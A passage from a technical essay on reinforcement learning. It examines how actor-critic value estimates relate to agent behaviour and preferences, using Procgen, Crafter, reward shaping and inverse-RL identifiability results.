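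If the actor and critic share a network, features the critic uses to recognize a level can also influence the actor, which may then fail on levels it hasn't seen. Raileanu and Fergus therefore gave the critic a separate network. They trained the actor's network to predict advantages as well as choose actions, because the advantage of a given action was about the same in both Ninja levels. In a second version, they also penalized the actor's network if another network could predict from the actor's internal features which of two screens had come first in an episode. This discouraged the actor's network from encoding how much of the level was left.

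The table gives their results after training on 200 levels. The scores for all 16 games are relative to ordinary PPO, and the CoinRun scores are out of 10.

| Method | 16 games, training levels | 16 games, new levels | CoinRun, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a shared network | 100 | 100 | 8.6 |
| Separate critic | 131.0 | 162.3 | 9.2 |
| Separate critic, with the penalty | 132.2 | 163.7 | 9.4 |

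With the separate critic, the value estimate still rose in a nearly straight line through an episode, while the advantage estimate showed no such trend. The penalty brought only a small further gain, but it did no harm overall, so an agent can play these games well even when training discourages its network from representing the information the critic most needs.

Raileanu and Fergus believed the advantage predictions were essential. Earlier work had found that agents with fully separate networks learned very badly, and the two researchers thought the actor needed a richer training signal to replace the critic's. They acknowledged having no firm theoretical argument for why predicting advantages helped.

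*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) revised that part of the account. In its Procgen experiments, predicting advantages made no noticeable difference. Separating the networks alone improved PPO, and the separated version beat a shared network with four times as many parameters.

They also measured what each network's internal features revealed once the two were apart. The figures are changes relative to a shared network.

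| What the features reveal | Actor's network | Critic's network |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level this is | −20% | +35% |
| How much reward will follow | +37% | +41% |
| Which action the agent took between two screens | +23% | −48% |
| Whether one screen directly followed another | −96% | +324% |

In an example from the same paper, an agent inspects parts on an assembly line and earns a reward each time it accepts a good part or rejects a defective one. The agent only needs to know whether the current part is defective, while a critic predicting the value under perfect play only needs to know how many parts are left, because a perfect inspector earns the same reward for either kind of part. Knowing the value alone therefore wouldn't tell someone whether to accept the next part.

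The second row of the table is odd because the separated actor's features revealed more about rewards, even though that actor no longer has to predict them. Garcin and colleagues traced this to the screens the agent saw, which contained more information about coming rewards. The actor's network extracted about the same share of that information as before. The critic still affects the actor's training through the advantage estimates, and this seems to push the agent toward situations where the coming reward is easier to predict. Separate networks therefore reduce the critic's influence on the actor but don't remove it.

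### One estimate for many levels

A critic that can't recognize the level has to compromise. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*, describe what it learns as an average:

V̄(s) = Σ_z q_z(s) V_z(s)

Here V_z(s) is the value of screen s in level z, and q_z(s) is the probability that the screen came from that level. The average can be wrong for every level it covers. In the paper's smallest example, an easy level and a hard one look identical when the agent chooses an action. The better action earns 1 in the easy level and 0.2 in the hard one, while the worse action earns 0.9 and 0, respectively. As the agent learns to choose the better action, the critic's estimate approaches 0.6, halfway between 1 and 0.2.

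This pushes the actor's updates in the wrong direction. In the easy level, the worse action earns 0.3 more than the critic predicted, so training makes it more likely. In the hard level, the better action earns 0.4 less than predicted, so training makes it less likely. Over many samples the errors average out and the agent still learns the better action, but more slowly and with more setbacks.

Liu and colleagues' solution was to give only the critic a label identifying the level the agent was in. The label was an arbitrary number with no information about the level's length or difficulty. Across the 16 Procgen games, the better of their two designs raised the average score on new levels by 40.8 percent. In CoinRun, the score rose from 5.76 to 6.80. When they also gave the label to the actor in BipedalWalker, in which a two-legged robot crosses rough terrain, performance collapsed on both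 the training terrains and new ones.

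## Crafter: predicted value falls as the agent gets what it works for

In Crafter, the critic's estimate seems to conflict with the agent's behavior during ordinary play, whereas in CoinRun the two diverged only after researchers had changed the levels. The Crafter agent reliably gathers materials and makes tools, but the critic's estimate falls as the agent succeeds. Naderi and colleagues found this while investigating what the critic had learned about the agent's world.

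### The game and the agent

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduces Crafter, a survival game with a new map for every episode. The player needs food, water and sleep, has to fend off zombies and skeletons, and can complete 22 achievements. Many of these depend on earlier ones. For instance, mining a diamond takes an iron pickaxe, which requires a table, a furnace, wood, coal and iron.

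The player gets a reward of 1 the first time they complete each achievement in an episode, and nothing for repeating it. They also lose 0.1 for each health point lost and gain 0.1 for each one regained. The episode ends when the player's health reaches zero, or after 10,000 steps.

*Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) introduced Craftax-Classic, a rebuilt version of Crafter that runs about 250 times faster. Naderi and colleagues trained a PPO agent in this version with a discount factor of 0.99. The agent has no memory. Its input is a list of 1,345 numbers describing the nearby squares, the player's condition and the inventory, but not which achievements the agent has already completed.

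Training ran for 100 billion steps, but the researchers studied the agent after 10 billion and recorded 10,000 new episodes, with a median length of 632 steps. In training logs from that point, the agent made a stone pickaxe in every episode and an iron pickaxe in 96.6 percent. It completed each of 20 achievements at least 91 percent of the time. The exceptions were collecting a diamond (30.5 percent) and eating a plant it had grown (20.3 percent). An earlier agent that Matthews and colleagues trained had trouble with the same two.

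### Why the estimate falls

In an episode that Naderi and colleagues plotted, the critic's estimate starts high, drops quickly as the agent collects achievements, and then stays near zero. By step 300 the agent has almost everything except a diamond. The estimate rises briefly when the agent finds one around step 610.

A made-up schedule produces the same decline. Suppose the agent completes one achievement every 15 steps until it has 20, and no reward follows.

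| Achievements completed | 0 | 10 | 15 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 5.9 | 4.8 | 3.3 | 0.9 | 0 |

The value falls because Crafter rewards each achievement only once per episode. In Seaquest, the estimate also dropped after every hit, but it soon rose again as new enemies appeared.

To predict this decline, the critic needs information about the agent's progress. Naderi and colleagues suspected that it used the inventory, and tested this with counterfactual edits, which change single features of recorded states. Starting from an empty inventory, they added wood, a wood pickaxe, stone and a stone pickaxe in turn, and the critic's value estimate generally fell.

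For a larger test, they took two states from each episode, one a fifth of the way through and one four-fifths through, and swapped their inventories. In 89.1 percent of the 10,000 pairs, the late inventory gave a lower predicted value than the early one in both scenes. The swap changed only the 12 inventory entries, so neither the surroundings nor the agent's health can explain the difference.

In normal play, a full inventory is a reliable sign that few points are left, but the critic would be wrong about an agent that got its tools some other way. Suppose someone gave the agent a stone pickaxe at the start without counting it as an achievement. The agent could start mining iron sooner, and it could still earn the point for making a stone pickaxe, because the code that Hafner (2021) released for the original game lets a player who already has one make another. The agent's prospects would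 improve, but this critic would probably predict less reward.

### A step down that is worth taking

The agent makes tools in nearly every episode, even though its predicted value is higher when it has none, so a high value doesn't show what the agent wants.

An agent's predicted value can fall when it gets what it works for, as in this example with made-up numbers. The agent is standing by a table with the materials for a stone pickaxe, in a state with a value of 5. If it makes the pickaxe, it earns 1 point and moves to a state with a value of 4.5. If it waits, it earns nothing and stays at a value of 5.

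Q(craft) = 1 + 0.99 × 4.5 ≈ 5.46

Q(wait) = 0 + 0.99 × 5 = 4.95

Crafting is better by about half a point even though it leads to the lower-valued state. The figures are consistent if the agent crafts on roughly one step in ten, which makes the average of the two action values 5. Crafting is the better choice as long as the next state is worth more than 3.99, so a 1-point reward can offset a drop in value of about 1 point.

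An agent that ignored immediate rewards and always moved to the state with the highest value would keep its materials and never make the pickaxe. Someone who read a value map as a list of preferences would expect the real agent to do the same.

Naderi and colleagues report a similar result for the wood pickaxe, which the agent needs for mining stone. When stone is in view, the critic typically gives a lower estimate if the agent has a wood pickaxe than if it doesn't. The researchers attribute this to the strong influence of the inventory. The agent made a wood pickaxe in every episode in the training log. That is much better evidence of its preferences than the critic's estimates are, at least between making a pickaxe and the other things it could have done at the time.

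### Testing whether the critic knows the rules

Naderi and colleagues used further edits to test whether the critic's estimates reflect the rules of the game. They wrote down how the edited versions of a state should rank if the critic had learned a rule, and counted how often its estimates matched that ranking.

The diamond test used four versions of the state just before the agent first mined a diamond in an episode, with and without the diamond and with and without the iron pickaxe. The version with both should rank highest, because the agent needs both to mine a diamond. The test excluded 21 states in which the agent had the materials for another iron pickaxe, since it could have replaced the missing one immediately.

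The iron test worked the same way with a stone pickaxe. For the plant test, the researchers changed a ripe plant into an unripe one, which the agent can't eat. The last two tests measured how much the estimate rose when water or a cow was in view. The increase should be largest when the agent's health and its water or food level are both low.

| Test | Recorded states | Estimates in the expected order |
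|---|---|---|
| Diamond and iron pickaxe | 3,483 | 95.6% |
| Iron and stone pickaxe | 6,567 | 87.7% |
| Ripe plant | 1,883 | 99.3% |
| Water | 9,473 | 82.3% |
| Cow | 9,692 | 83.2% |

If the critic's estimates were unrelated to the edits, the expected version would rank highest about a quarter of the time in the diamond test and half the time in the plant test. The critic ranked it highest far more often than that. A critic that raised its estimate whenever a diamond was visible would also have failed the diamond test, because removing the pickaxe would have made no difference.

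The diamond test doesn't quite prove that the critic combines the two facts. A critic that added one fixed bonus for a diamond and another for an iron pickaxe would also rank the version with both highest. To rule this out, the researchers would have to check whether a diamond adds more to the estimate when the agent has the pickaxe than when it doesn't. They made this kind of comparison for water, with the agent's health low. In 98.5 percent of states, the sight of water raised the estimate more when the agent's water level was empty than when it was full.

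The conclusions are also limited because each diamond state came from just before a success. The test shows that the critic recognizes a diamond the agent is about to mine, but not that it can estimate the chances of reaching a distant one. And when the researchers removed a diamond, they replaced it with stone, which the agent can also mine.

Early in training, when the agent had never collected an item, the critic's rankings for that item were erratic. They improved as the agent began to succeed. A forecast should behave this way, since a diamond adds nothing to the expected return of an agent that never mines one.

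The edits show more precisely than saliency maps which features the critic's forecast depends on, but they don't show what the agent values. Ripeness added 0.65 to the estimate on average. As with the enemies in Seaquest, though, an accurate forecast would rise whether the agent wanted the point, the food, or neither.

### Lava and the value of stopping

The agent ended the game by walking into lava in 69.0 percent of the recorded episodes. In 71.8 percent of those cases, the critic's estimate was negative just before the final step. Food, water or energy was at 2 or below (out of 9) in 99.2 percent of them, and the agent had full health in 57.2 percent.

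Naderi and colleagues call states with negative estimates "depressed" and describe the agent's moves into lava as suicide. They compare the agent to successful people who become depressed after achieving all their goals, and suggest that more capable agents will need some deeper meaning in their existence.

A simpler explanation lies in the rewards. In Craftax-Classic, stepping into lava ends the episode without a penalty, and no rewards can follow, so the step is worth zero. An agent that keeps playing may lose health. In Hafner's code, a player with unmet needs loses one health point every 16 steps. With the same timing in Craftax-Classic, an agent that started with nine health points and never recovered would lose them all over 144 steps. After discounting, the penalties for those losses add up to −0.44. An agent with no other rewards ahead would therefore do better by stepping into the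 lava.

Even an agent that recovered its lost health would have a slightly negative discounted total. Naderi and colleagues consider an agent with full health and every achievement completed, which can earn reward only by losing a health point and then regaining it. If it loses the point on the 10th step and regains it on the 36th, the total is −0.091 + 0.070, or −0.021, because the loss comes first and is discounted less.

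The level of V matters here because one of the options has a fixed value. When lava is one step away, the advantage of stepping into it is

A(s, lava) = 0 − V(s) = −V(s)

so a negative V means that ending the episode has a higher expected return than the agent's usual behavior. In most choices, only the differences between the options count, and a low V affects all of them alike. But a low V for continuing doesn't lower the value of lava.

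This comparison influences the actor during training. If the agent steps into lava from a state with an estimate of −0.1, the error is 0 − (−0.1), or +0.1, and training makes that step more likely. If the estimate is 5, the error is −5, and training makes the step less likely. The agent can learn when to walk into lava this way without consulting the critic after training or feeling anything about its prospects.

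### Other agents with an exit

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove a more general version of this result for an idealized agent that knows exactly how its environment works and always maximizes expected reward. They treat death as a state with zero reward forever. The agent avoids certain death if no reward is ever negative and some option is worth more than zero, but if all rewards are negative, it seeks certain death whenever an action leads to it.

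A designer could therefore reverse the agent's behavior by subtracting the same amount from every reward. In the textbook gridworld, this kind of change shifted every cell's value equally because the game never ended. In Crafter, subtracting 0.01 points from every step's reward would lower the value of surviving indefinitely by 1 point, but the value of stepping into lava by only 0.01.

*Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (Gao, 2021) describes a small grid with one exit worth 1 point and another worth −1. When the agent loses more than about 1.63 points per step, it generally does best to head for the nearest exit, even if that exit is worth −1. When it earns points for each step, it does best to avoid both exits. Gao labels these cases "when life is painful" and "when life is good", but they differ only in the reward per step.

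The same effect can distort imitation learning, in which an agent learns from demonstrations. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018), Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues explain that many such methods generate their own rewards but implicitly assign zero reward to the end of an episode. When the generated rewards are mostly negative, as they often are early in training, agents tend to finish early instead of imitating the demonstrations. *DERAIL* (2020) includes a test for this bias, in which an agent can move back and forth between two states or end the episode by going to a third. It should keep moving if it earns 1 point per step and leave if it loses 1 point per step.

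Lava has a value of zero in the version of Crafter that Naderi and colleagues used. EnvPool's *Craftax*, the documentation for another version of the software, lists lava in the classic game as an ending separate from death. In Hafner's original code, by contrast, lava sets the player's health to zero, and the usual penalty for lost health applies. An agent with full health would lose 0.9 points by stepping into lava, so a slightly negative forecast would no longer be a reason to do it.

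### What the explanation leaves out

In 28 percent of the lava endings, the critic's estimate wasn't negative. Some of these may have been accidents. When the estimate is barely above zero, the agent loses almost nothing by falling into lava, so training does little to teach it to avoid lava. Training also included a small bonus for varied choices, which could occasionally lead the agent to step into lava.

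A negative estimate doesn't prove that the step was deliberate either. If the agent were certain to enter the lava, an accurate critic would predict exactly zero, because no reward would follow. A negative estimate therefore means either that the agent might have done something else or that the critic was slightly off, which can easily give an estimate so close to zero the wrong sign. The 71.8 percent figure would be more informative alongside the share of negative estimates in similar states where the agent was next to lava but stayed out of it.

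The comparison with people who have achieved everything doesn't fit most of the episodes. The agent ended up in lava in 78.0 percent of episodes where it collected a diamond and 64.2 percent of those where it didn't. Since most episodes had no diamond, about 60 percent of the lava endings happened while the agent could still earn that achievement. The predicted value can be negative in those cases too, because at a discount factor of 0.99, a diamond 300 steps away adds only 0.05 to it, even if the agent is sure to get the diamond.

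The higher rate after a diamond fits the idea that the agent leaves when little reward remains. But lava and diamonds both occur in the mountains, so an agent that finds a diamond may have spent more time near lava.

Where the negative forecast does explain the behavior, it is evidence of a prospect preference for ending the episode over continuing, given the agent's expected losses, but not of an outcome preference for death. An agent that only avoided losing health points would also end the episode, and it might continue if food and water were easy to get.

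### Adding a penalty for death

Naderi and colleagues also trained a new agent with a 2-point penalty for dying, including in lava. They report that it no longer ended episodes this way and did much better at collecting diamonds and eating plants.

The result shows that the behavior depended on the rewards, as the simple explanation predicts. It doesn't show how many of the original lava entries were deliberate, because a penalty also teaches an agent to avoid accidents. It also doesn't show that the new agent had fewer negative forecasts. In the earlier example of an agent that loses all its health over 144 steps, adding the penalty at the end lowers the value of its state from −0.44 to −0.92, so by the researchers' definition it is more "depressed" than before. But stepping into lava is now worth −2, so the agent does better by staying alive.

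Longer survival plausibly explains the improvement on the two hardest achievements, since it gives an agent more time to find diamonds and wait for plants to ripen. The size of the improvement is less certain, because Naderi and colleagues trained one agent with the penalty and one without, on different learning-rate schedules. After 10 billion steps, the agent with the penalty had finished its schedule, while the original was only a tenth of the way through its own.

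The researchers' editing method could help tell accidents from deliberate exits in the original agent. They could take recorded states beside lava, raise or lower the food and water levels, and measure the actor's probability of stepping in. If the agent leaves because it is about to lose health, that probability should fall when food and water are full.

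## Which part of a value estimate can affect what an agent does

The CoinRun agent left the position its critic rated highest, while a tic-tac-toe program that looks up the value of each possible move would always pick the highest. Both use value estimates, but at different times and for different comparisons. Three common designs show when a high value can influence a choice.

### Three ways to use values

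A Q-learning agent such as DQN compares the action values in its current state. Each action value is the sum of V(s) and the action's advantage. V(s) is the same for every action, so it can't affect which action has the highest value. Wang and colleagues, who designed the dueling network, note that its advantage branch is enough to choose actions. In Seaquest, where the average state value was about 15, subtracting 15 from every action value wouldn't change any of the agent's moves.

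A state's value does affect the choice made one step earlier. Suppose one door leads to a room worth 8 and another to a room worth 3, with no reward for going through either. Each door's action value includes the discounted value of the room behind it, so the difference between the rooms affects which door the agent takes. Once the agent is inside, the room's value is common to all its options, so it doesn't affect which one the agent takes.

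Accurate state values therefore help an agent learn, even though they cancel out when it compares actions in the same state. Wang and colleagues tested this in a set of corridors by adding actions that did nothing. With five actions, the dueling network and an ordinary one learned at about the same speed. With 10 and 20 actions, the dueling network did better because it could learn one state value and share it among all the similar actions.

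A planning agent uses a model of its environment to look ahead. In the simplest version, it scores each action by the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, searches many moves ahead and uses a value network to judge the positions it reaches. The agent needs the model because it can't choose an action from state values alone. It also has to know where each action leads, as *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (Zou, Ren and colleagues, 2019) notes.

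This design comes closest to justifying the usual reading of a value map, because the agent compares the values of different states. But it compares only states it can reach from where it is, and it also counts the rewards along the way. That is why a planner would have the can-collecting robot wait when its battery is low, even though recharging leads to a better state.

Even in planning, the overall level of the values usually cancels out. Adding 10 to the value of every state changes no decision if the planner looks equally far ahead along each option. But if it looks one step ahead along one path and five along another, with a discount factor of 0.9, the first path gains 9 points and the second only 5.9. The level also matters when one option has a fixed value, like the zero-valued exit in Crafter.

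In an actor-critic method, the critic normally influences the actor only during training, as in CoinRun. A value estimate can therefore help form the agent's habits without being used to choose its next move.

### Why the state's own value cancels in training

Actor-critic programs subtract V(s) when they train the actor, and this subtraction doesn't change the average direction of the update. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) prove in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that the same is true of subtracting any quantity fixed before the agent picks its action.

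Let θ stand for the actor's adjustable numbers. After the agent takes action a in state s, training changes θ in proportion to

∇log π(a|s) × [ Q(s,a) − b(s) ]

The symbol ∇log π(a|s) is the direction that makes action a more likely, and b(s) is a baseline, which may be V(s) or any other number that depends only on the state. To find the baseline's average effect, we weight each action by its probability:

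Σₐ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) b(s) = b(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s) = b(s) ∇ Σₐ π(a|s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

The first step works because ∇log π equals ∇π divided by π, so the probabilities cancel. The last step works because the action probabilities add up to 1 for any θ. Making one action more likely must make others less likely, so adding the same bonus to every action doesn't change the average update.

In a made-up example, an agent chooses left or right with equal probability, and a single number θ controls those probabilities. Going left has a value of 11 and going right has a value of 10. A positive update to θ makes left more likely.

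| Version | Update after going left | Update after going right | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|
| No baseline | +5.5 | −5.0 | +0.25 |
| No baseline, 1,000 added to both values | +505.5 | −505.0 | +0.25 |
| Baseline of V(s) = 10.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

The average update depends only on the one-point difference between the actions. The extra 1,000 points make individual updates vary widely, so a program learning from a few samples could easily shift toward the worse action. Subtracting V(s) removes this variation. The critic's estimate of the current state therefore affects how smoothly the actor learns, but not what it learns on average.

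The next state's value doesn't cancel, because it depends on the action. Suppose two actions lead to states that are both worth 5, but the critic scores one state at 6. An actor trained on one-step errors, r + γV(s′) − V(s), will learn to favor the action that leads to that state. If the critic had overrated the current state instead, the average update would have been correct.

Schulman and colleagues developed a way to control this problem. They add up the errors from later steps as well, multiplying each by a further factor of γλ:

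estimated advantage = δ₀ + γλ δ₁ + (γλ)² δ₂ + …

Here δ is the one-step error and λ is a number between 0 and 1. When λ is 1, all the later value estimates cancel, leaving the actual return minus V(s). Errors in the critic then cause no bias, but the updates are noisy. When λ is 0, only the one-step error remains. In between, the next state's estimate has a weight of γ(1 − λ). At the common settings of γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, a one-point mistake about the next state shifts the estimated advantage by about 0.05. In the paper's experiments with simulated walking robots, setting λ to 0 caused too much bias, and the robots learned poorly.

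A critic's mistakes can therefore leave lasting habits in the actor. We still have to examine the actor to find such a habit, because later training may have corrected it.

### Redrawing the map without changing the best behavior

State values can also change greatly without changing which actions are best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* while studying reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to help an agent learn.

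Carelessly chosen shaping rewards can teach an agent the wrong behavior. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the 1999 result, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per move and earns 100 for reaching a goal. A designer adds 3 points for each move in the right direction. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so the rider can collect points forever by going back and forth without reaching the goal. Something similar happened in a 1998 experiment, where a simulated bicycle learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

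The solution is to take the bonus back when the agent retreats. The designer assigns every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this to the reward for each move:

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the potential rises by 3 with each step toward the goal and there is no discounting, moving forward earns 2 points and moving back loses 4. The round trip loses 2 points, the same as before the designer added the potential.

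The same cancellation happens over a whole episode. Discounting the extra rewards and adding them up gives

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Every route from s₀ therefore loses the same amount, Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. For any policy, this gives

V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

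Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s)

A′(s,a) = A(s,a)

The result holds only if the shaping uses the same discount factor as the return and the potentials are bounded. If episodes can end, the potential of an ending state must be zero. Klassen adds that, without discounting, every policy must eventually reach an end. Conversely, Ng and colleagues proved that any other kind of change to the rewards, except multiplying them all by a positive number, can alter which policy is best in some environment.

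Adding a constant c to every reward is a special case, with a potential of −c/(1 − γ) everywhere. This is why an extra 0.3 points per step raised the value of every cell in the textbook grid by 3 without favoring any move. A similar change can affect what an agent does in a game with an exit because the potential at the exit isn't zero, which violates the condition.

### A value map of zeros

If the potential is V*, the state values under the best policy, then every state's value under that policy becomes V*(s) − V*(s), which is zero. The best behavior is still the same as before.

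The can-collecting robot is an example, since it starts with the best policy, which is to search when its battery is full and wait when it is low. The table is based on the assumption that when the robot searches on a low battery, half the time it collects two cans and its battery stays low, and the other half it has to be rescued and ends up fully charged.

| Charge and action | Original action value | Action value after shaping with V* |
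|---|---|---|
| High, search | 15.91 | 0 |
| High, wait | 15.82 | −0.09 |
| Low, wait | 15.00 | 0 |
| Low, recharge | 14.32 | −0.68 |
| Low, search | 13.41 | −1.59 |

The right-hand column contains only advantages, so it leaves out the difference between a full battery and a low one but keeps everything the robot needs to choose an action.

Zou and colleagues show that, under the new rewards, the best action in each state has an expected immediate reward of zero and every other action has a negative one. An agent could therefore identify a bad action from its average immediate reward, without waiting for later outcomes. A single reward can still be misleading. When the robot searches on a full battery, the new reward is +0.41 if the battery stays full and −0.41 if it drains. This variation is the luck term from the blackjack example, multiplied by the discount factor.

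A designer would have to know V* in advance to do this, so it isn't a shortcut to solving a new task. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) calls this a circular problem and uses the agent's current value estimates instead. Ng and colleagues used rough guesses of V*, such as the distance to the goal adjusted for how often moves fail.

A designer could also choose potentials that produce almost any map. Potentials of 15.9 for a full battery and −85 for a low one would give the robot a value of 0 when full and 100 when low. With a low battery, recharging would then earn 99.3 points and lead to a state worth 0. Waiting would earn 10 points and keep the robot in a state worth 100, or 90 after discounting. Waiting is still better by 0.68, as before. A planner would misjudge the options if it compared only the values of the next states without counting the rewards.

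The shaped and original rewards rank all policies from any given starting state in the same order, even if the environment's dynamics change. No choice among policies could therefore distinguish an agent that maximized one from an agent that maximized the other. If a preference is a disposition that shows in an agent's choices, the two agents have the same preferences despite their different value maps, so the new rewards change the map without giving the agent new goals.

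An agent trained with shaping could still behave differently during training from one trained without it, since shaping can make a task much easier to learn. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that adding Φ(s) to an agent's initial action values has the same effect on learning as giving it the shaping rewards. Both agents make the same updates, and under a broad class of rules for choosing actions, their behavior is indistinguishable.

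### How far values and behavior can pin down a reward

Shaping also limits what an observer can infer about an agent's reward from its behavior. Even if we assume that the agent maximizes some reward, its behavior may fit many different rewards. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out exactly how ambiguous the reward remains given several kinds of evidence, assuming unlimited data and a known environment.

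| Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Exact action values | How the reward for an action varies with the next state, as long as the average is the same |
| Action probabilities of an agent that makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones | The same, plus any potential-based shaping |
| Which actions are best in each state | Any change that keeps the same actions best |

Action values reveal more than behavior does because they include levels that cancel out when the agent compares actions. But that extra information is about the reward signal, which may differ from what the agent wants.

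The last row is the least informative. As *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, if an agent always takes the best action, its choices don't show how much better that action is than the others. Occasional mistakes help because their frequency indicates how much worse they are than the best action.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, found a particularly close connection to value maps. They consider an agent that receives a small bonus for keeping its choices varied, so it takes every action with some probability. For any such policy π and any value map v, they prove that exactly one reward function makes π the best policy and v its value map:

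r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[ v(s′) | s,a ]

In this formula, λ sets the size of the bonus for variety. An observer who knows the agent's policy perfectly could still choose any value map and find a reward to match it.

A grid with 25 cells and four actions has 100 rewards to infer, one for each action in each cell. The policy supplies only 75 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each cell must add up to 1. The 25 missing numbers can be the values of the 25 cells, so a value map displays exactly what behavior leaves undetermined. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from the same ambiguity and resolves it by picking one standard reward from the many that fit. That choice is a convention, so it adds no information about the agent.

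More varied evidence can narrow the possibilities. Cao and colleagues show that observing a reward's best policies under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine that reward up to a constant. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons between short pieces of behavior can determine the reward for every transition that can happen. Their proof assumes that the person comparing the pieces makes mistakes in a precise pattern, with more mistakes when the two are nearly equal.

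The remaining ambiguity may be harmless if the goal is only to reproduce good behavior in the same environment, but it matters more when the environment changes. In the robot's starting case, the action values would be the same if a search on a full battery earned 2 points either way, or 4 points when the battery stayed full and nothing when it drained. With a sturdier battery that drained one time in ten, the average reward would be 2 points under the first reward scheme and 3.6 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any action whose results have changed, the original action values may place no limit on its new expected reward.

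Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stress that understanding an agent's motives requires a correct account of how its goals lead to its actions, as well as a reward that reproduces its behavior. Most methods assume that the agent acts nearly optimally, which describes people poorly and may also describe trained networks poorly.

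### Could human preferences be critic values?

Some people who model the brain as an actor-critic system propose instead that human preferences are largely a critic's estimates, and that "value" may mean nearly the same thing for a person as it does in reinforcement learning.

The proposal starts from experiments on dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. If a light comes on three seconds before a hungry mouse gets a food pellet, its dopamine system gradually starts responding to the light and stops responding to the expected food. If food follows only half the time, the response to the light is about half as large. An actor-critic program's error signal behaves in much the same way.

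Supporters extend this account to human planning. They propose that a person imagines the result of a plan and something like a critic scores it, much as a chess program scores a position several moves ahead. Someone who values freedom would then have a critic that gives high scores to plans likely to bring it about. If advanced AI systems worked this way too, developers might be able to inspect or edit their values in one place. The evidence for this extension is indirect, since the most precise measurements come from animals that expect simple rewards within seconds.

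A common objection to inferring preferences from the reward system is that heroin would strongly excite it, but it would be wrong to conclude that someone who avoids the drug prefers to take it. In this framework, the avoidance is a learned disposition that belongs to the actor, so someone who examined only the reward system would miss it.

Supporters can reply that a person who thinks about heroin also foresees addiction, and that the critic gives this future a very low score. The critic also trained the actor, so even habitual avoidance reflects the critic's past estimates. The objection then has to be the narrower one that the actor's habits may generalize differently from the critic's estimates, and that the person acts on the habits when the two differ.

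Both sides describe something that can happen. When a person deliberates by comparing predicted results, the scores help determine the choice, and differences between them could reasonably count as preferences. The scores may have no immediate effect when a person acts from habit. How often each happens is an empirical question that the dopamine results don't settle.

Even on the favorable view, the level of a single estimate doesn't show what an agent prefers. A hungry person may expect more pleasure just before dinner than just after it, but they still want to eat. Their preference depends on how eating compares with not eating.

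### Can an agent do without values?

Some neuroscientists have proposed explaining animal learning without values, using policy-gradient methods, which adjust action probabilities directly. Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, argue that these methods still need values for learning, though not for acting.

The simplest such method, REINFORCE, has no critic. It runs an episode, adds up the rewards that followed each action, and makes actions with high totals more likely. Each total is a one-sample estimate of the action's value. The immediate reward generally can't replace this total, because an action with no immediate reward may lead to a large reward later. The two are interchangeable only in tasks where actions have no later consequences, as in many laboratory experiments.

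Fox and Loewenstein call these estimates "volatile" because the program discards them after use. A critic's estimates are persistent, since the program stores and updates them. Q-learning has the opposite arrangement, with persistent values and a volatile policy that it recomputes at each choice. Fox and Loewenstein acknowledge that some policy-gradient methods keep a running trace of past actions and never represent a value directly, though the value can still be calculated from what they store.

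They argue that the need for values comes from the task itself, because any method for maximizing expected future reward has to estimate somehow how much reward followed an action. An animal may face a different version of this task, since it may care about risk, see only part of its surroundings, or discount the future differently. In that case, the standard value function might not exist.

Removing the critic doesn't remove evaluation from learning, as they argue, but it doesn't follow that the evaluations are the agent's preferences. An agent trained with REINFORCE has no stored value map to inspect, yet it still favors some actions over others. An observer would have to find those preferences in its policy.

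### What each design allows a reader to infer

The same difference in value can be good evidence about one agent and poor evidence about another.

| Design | What the running agent compares | What a difference in value can show |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Action values in the current state | Which available action it prefers as things stand |
| Planning by search | Rewards plus discounted values along the paths it considers | Which reachable prospect it prefers |
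| Actor-critic | Action probabilities, without the critic | Which actions training was likely to encourage |

In the first two designs, the estimates can express a prospect preference even when they are wrong. A Q-learning agent that overrates a dangerous shortcut will take it, just as Tony goes to his second-choice pizzeria because he believes his first choice is closed. Correcting the error might reverse the choice without changing which outcome the agent wants.

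In an actor-critic agent, the critic's estimates are only a clue to what the agent wants. If they favor one action but the actor regularly takes another, the actor's behavior is better evidence. The critic and actor often agree because the critic helped train the actor, but their agreement needs to be checked in each new setting.

None of the three designs justifies comparing the values of two states that the agent never chooses between. A Space Invaders screen may have a value of 10 and a Seaquest screen a value of 15, but no decision in either game depends on the difference. The same applies to two moments in one episode, as in Pong, because shaping could reverse the order of their values without changing any advantage.

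## What evidence would show a preference

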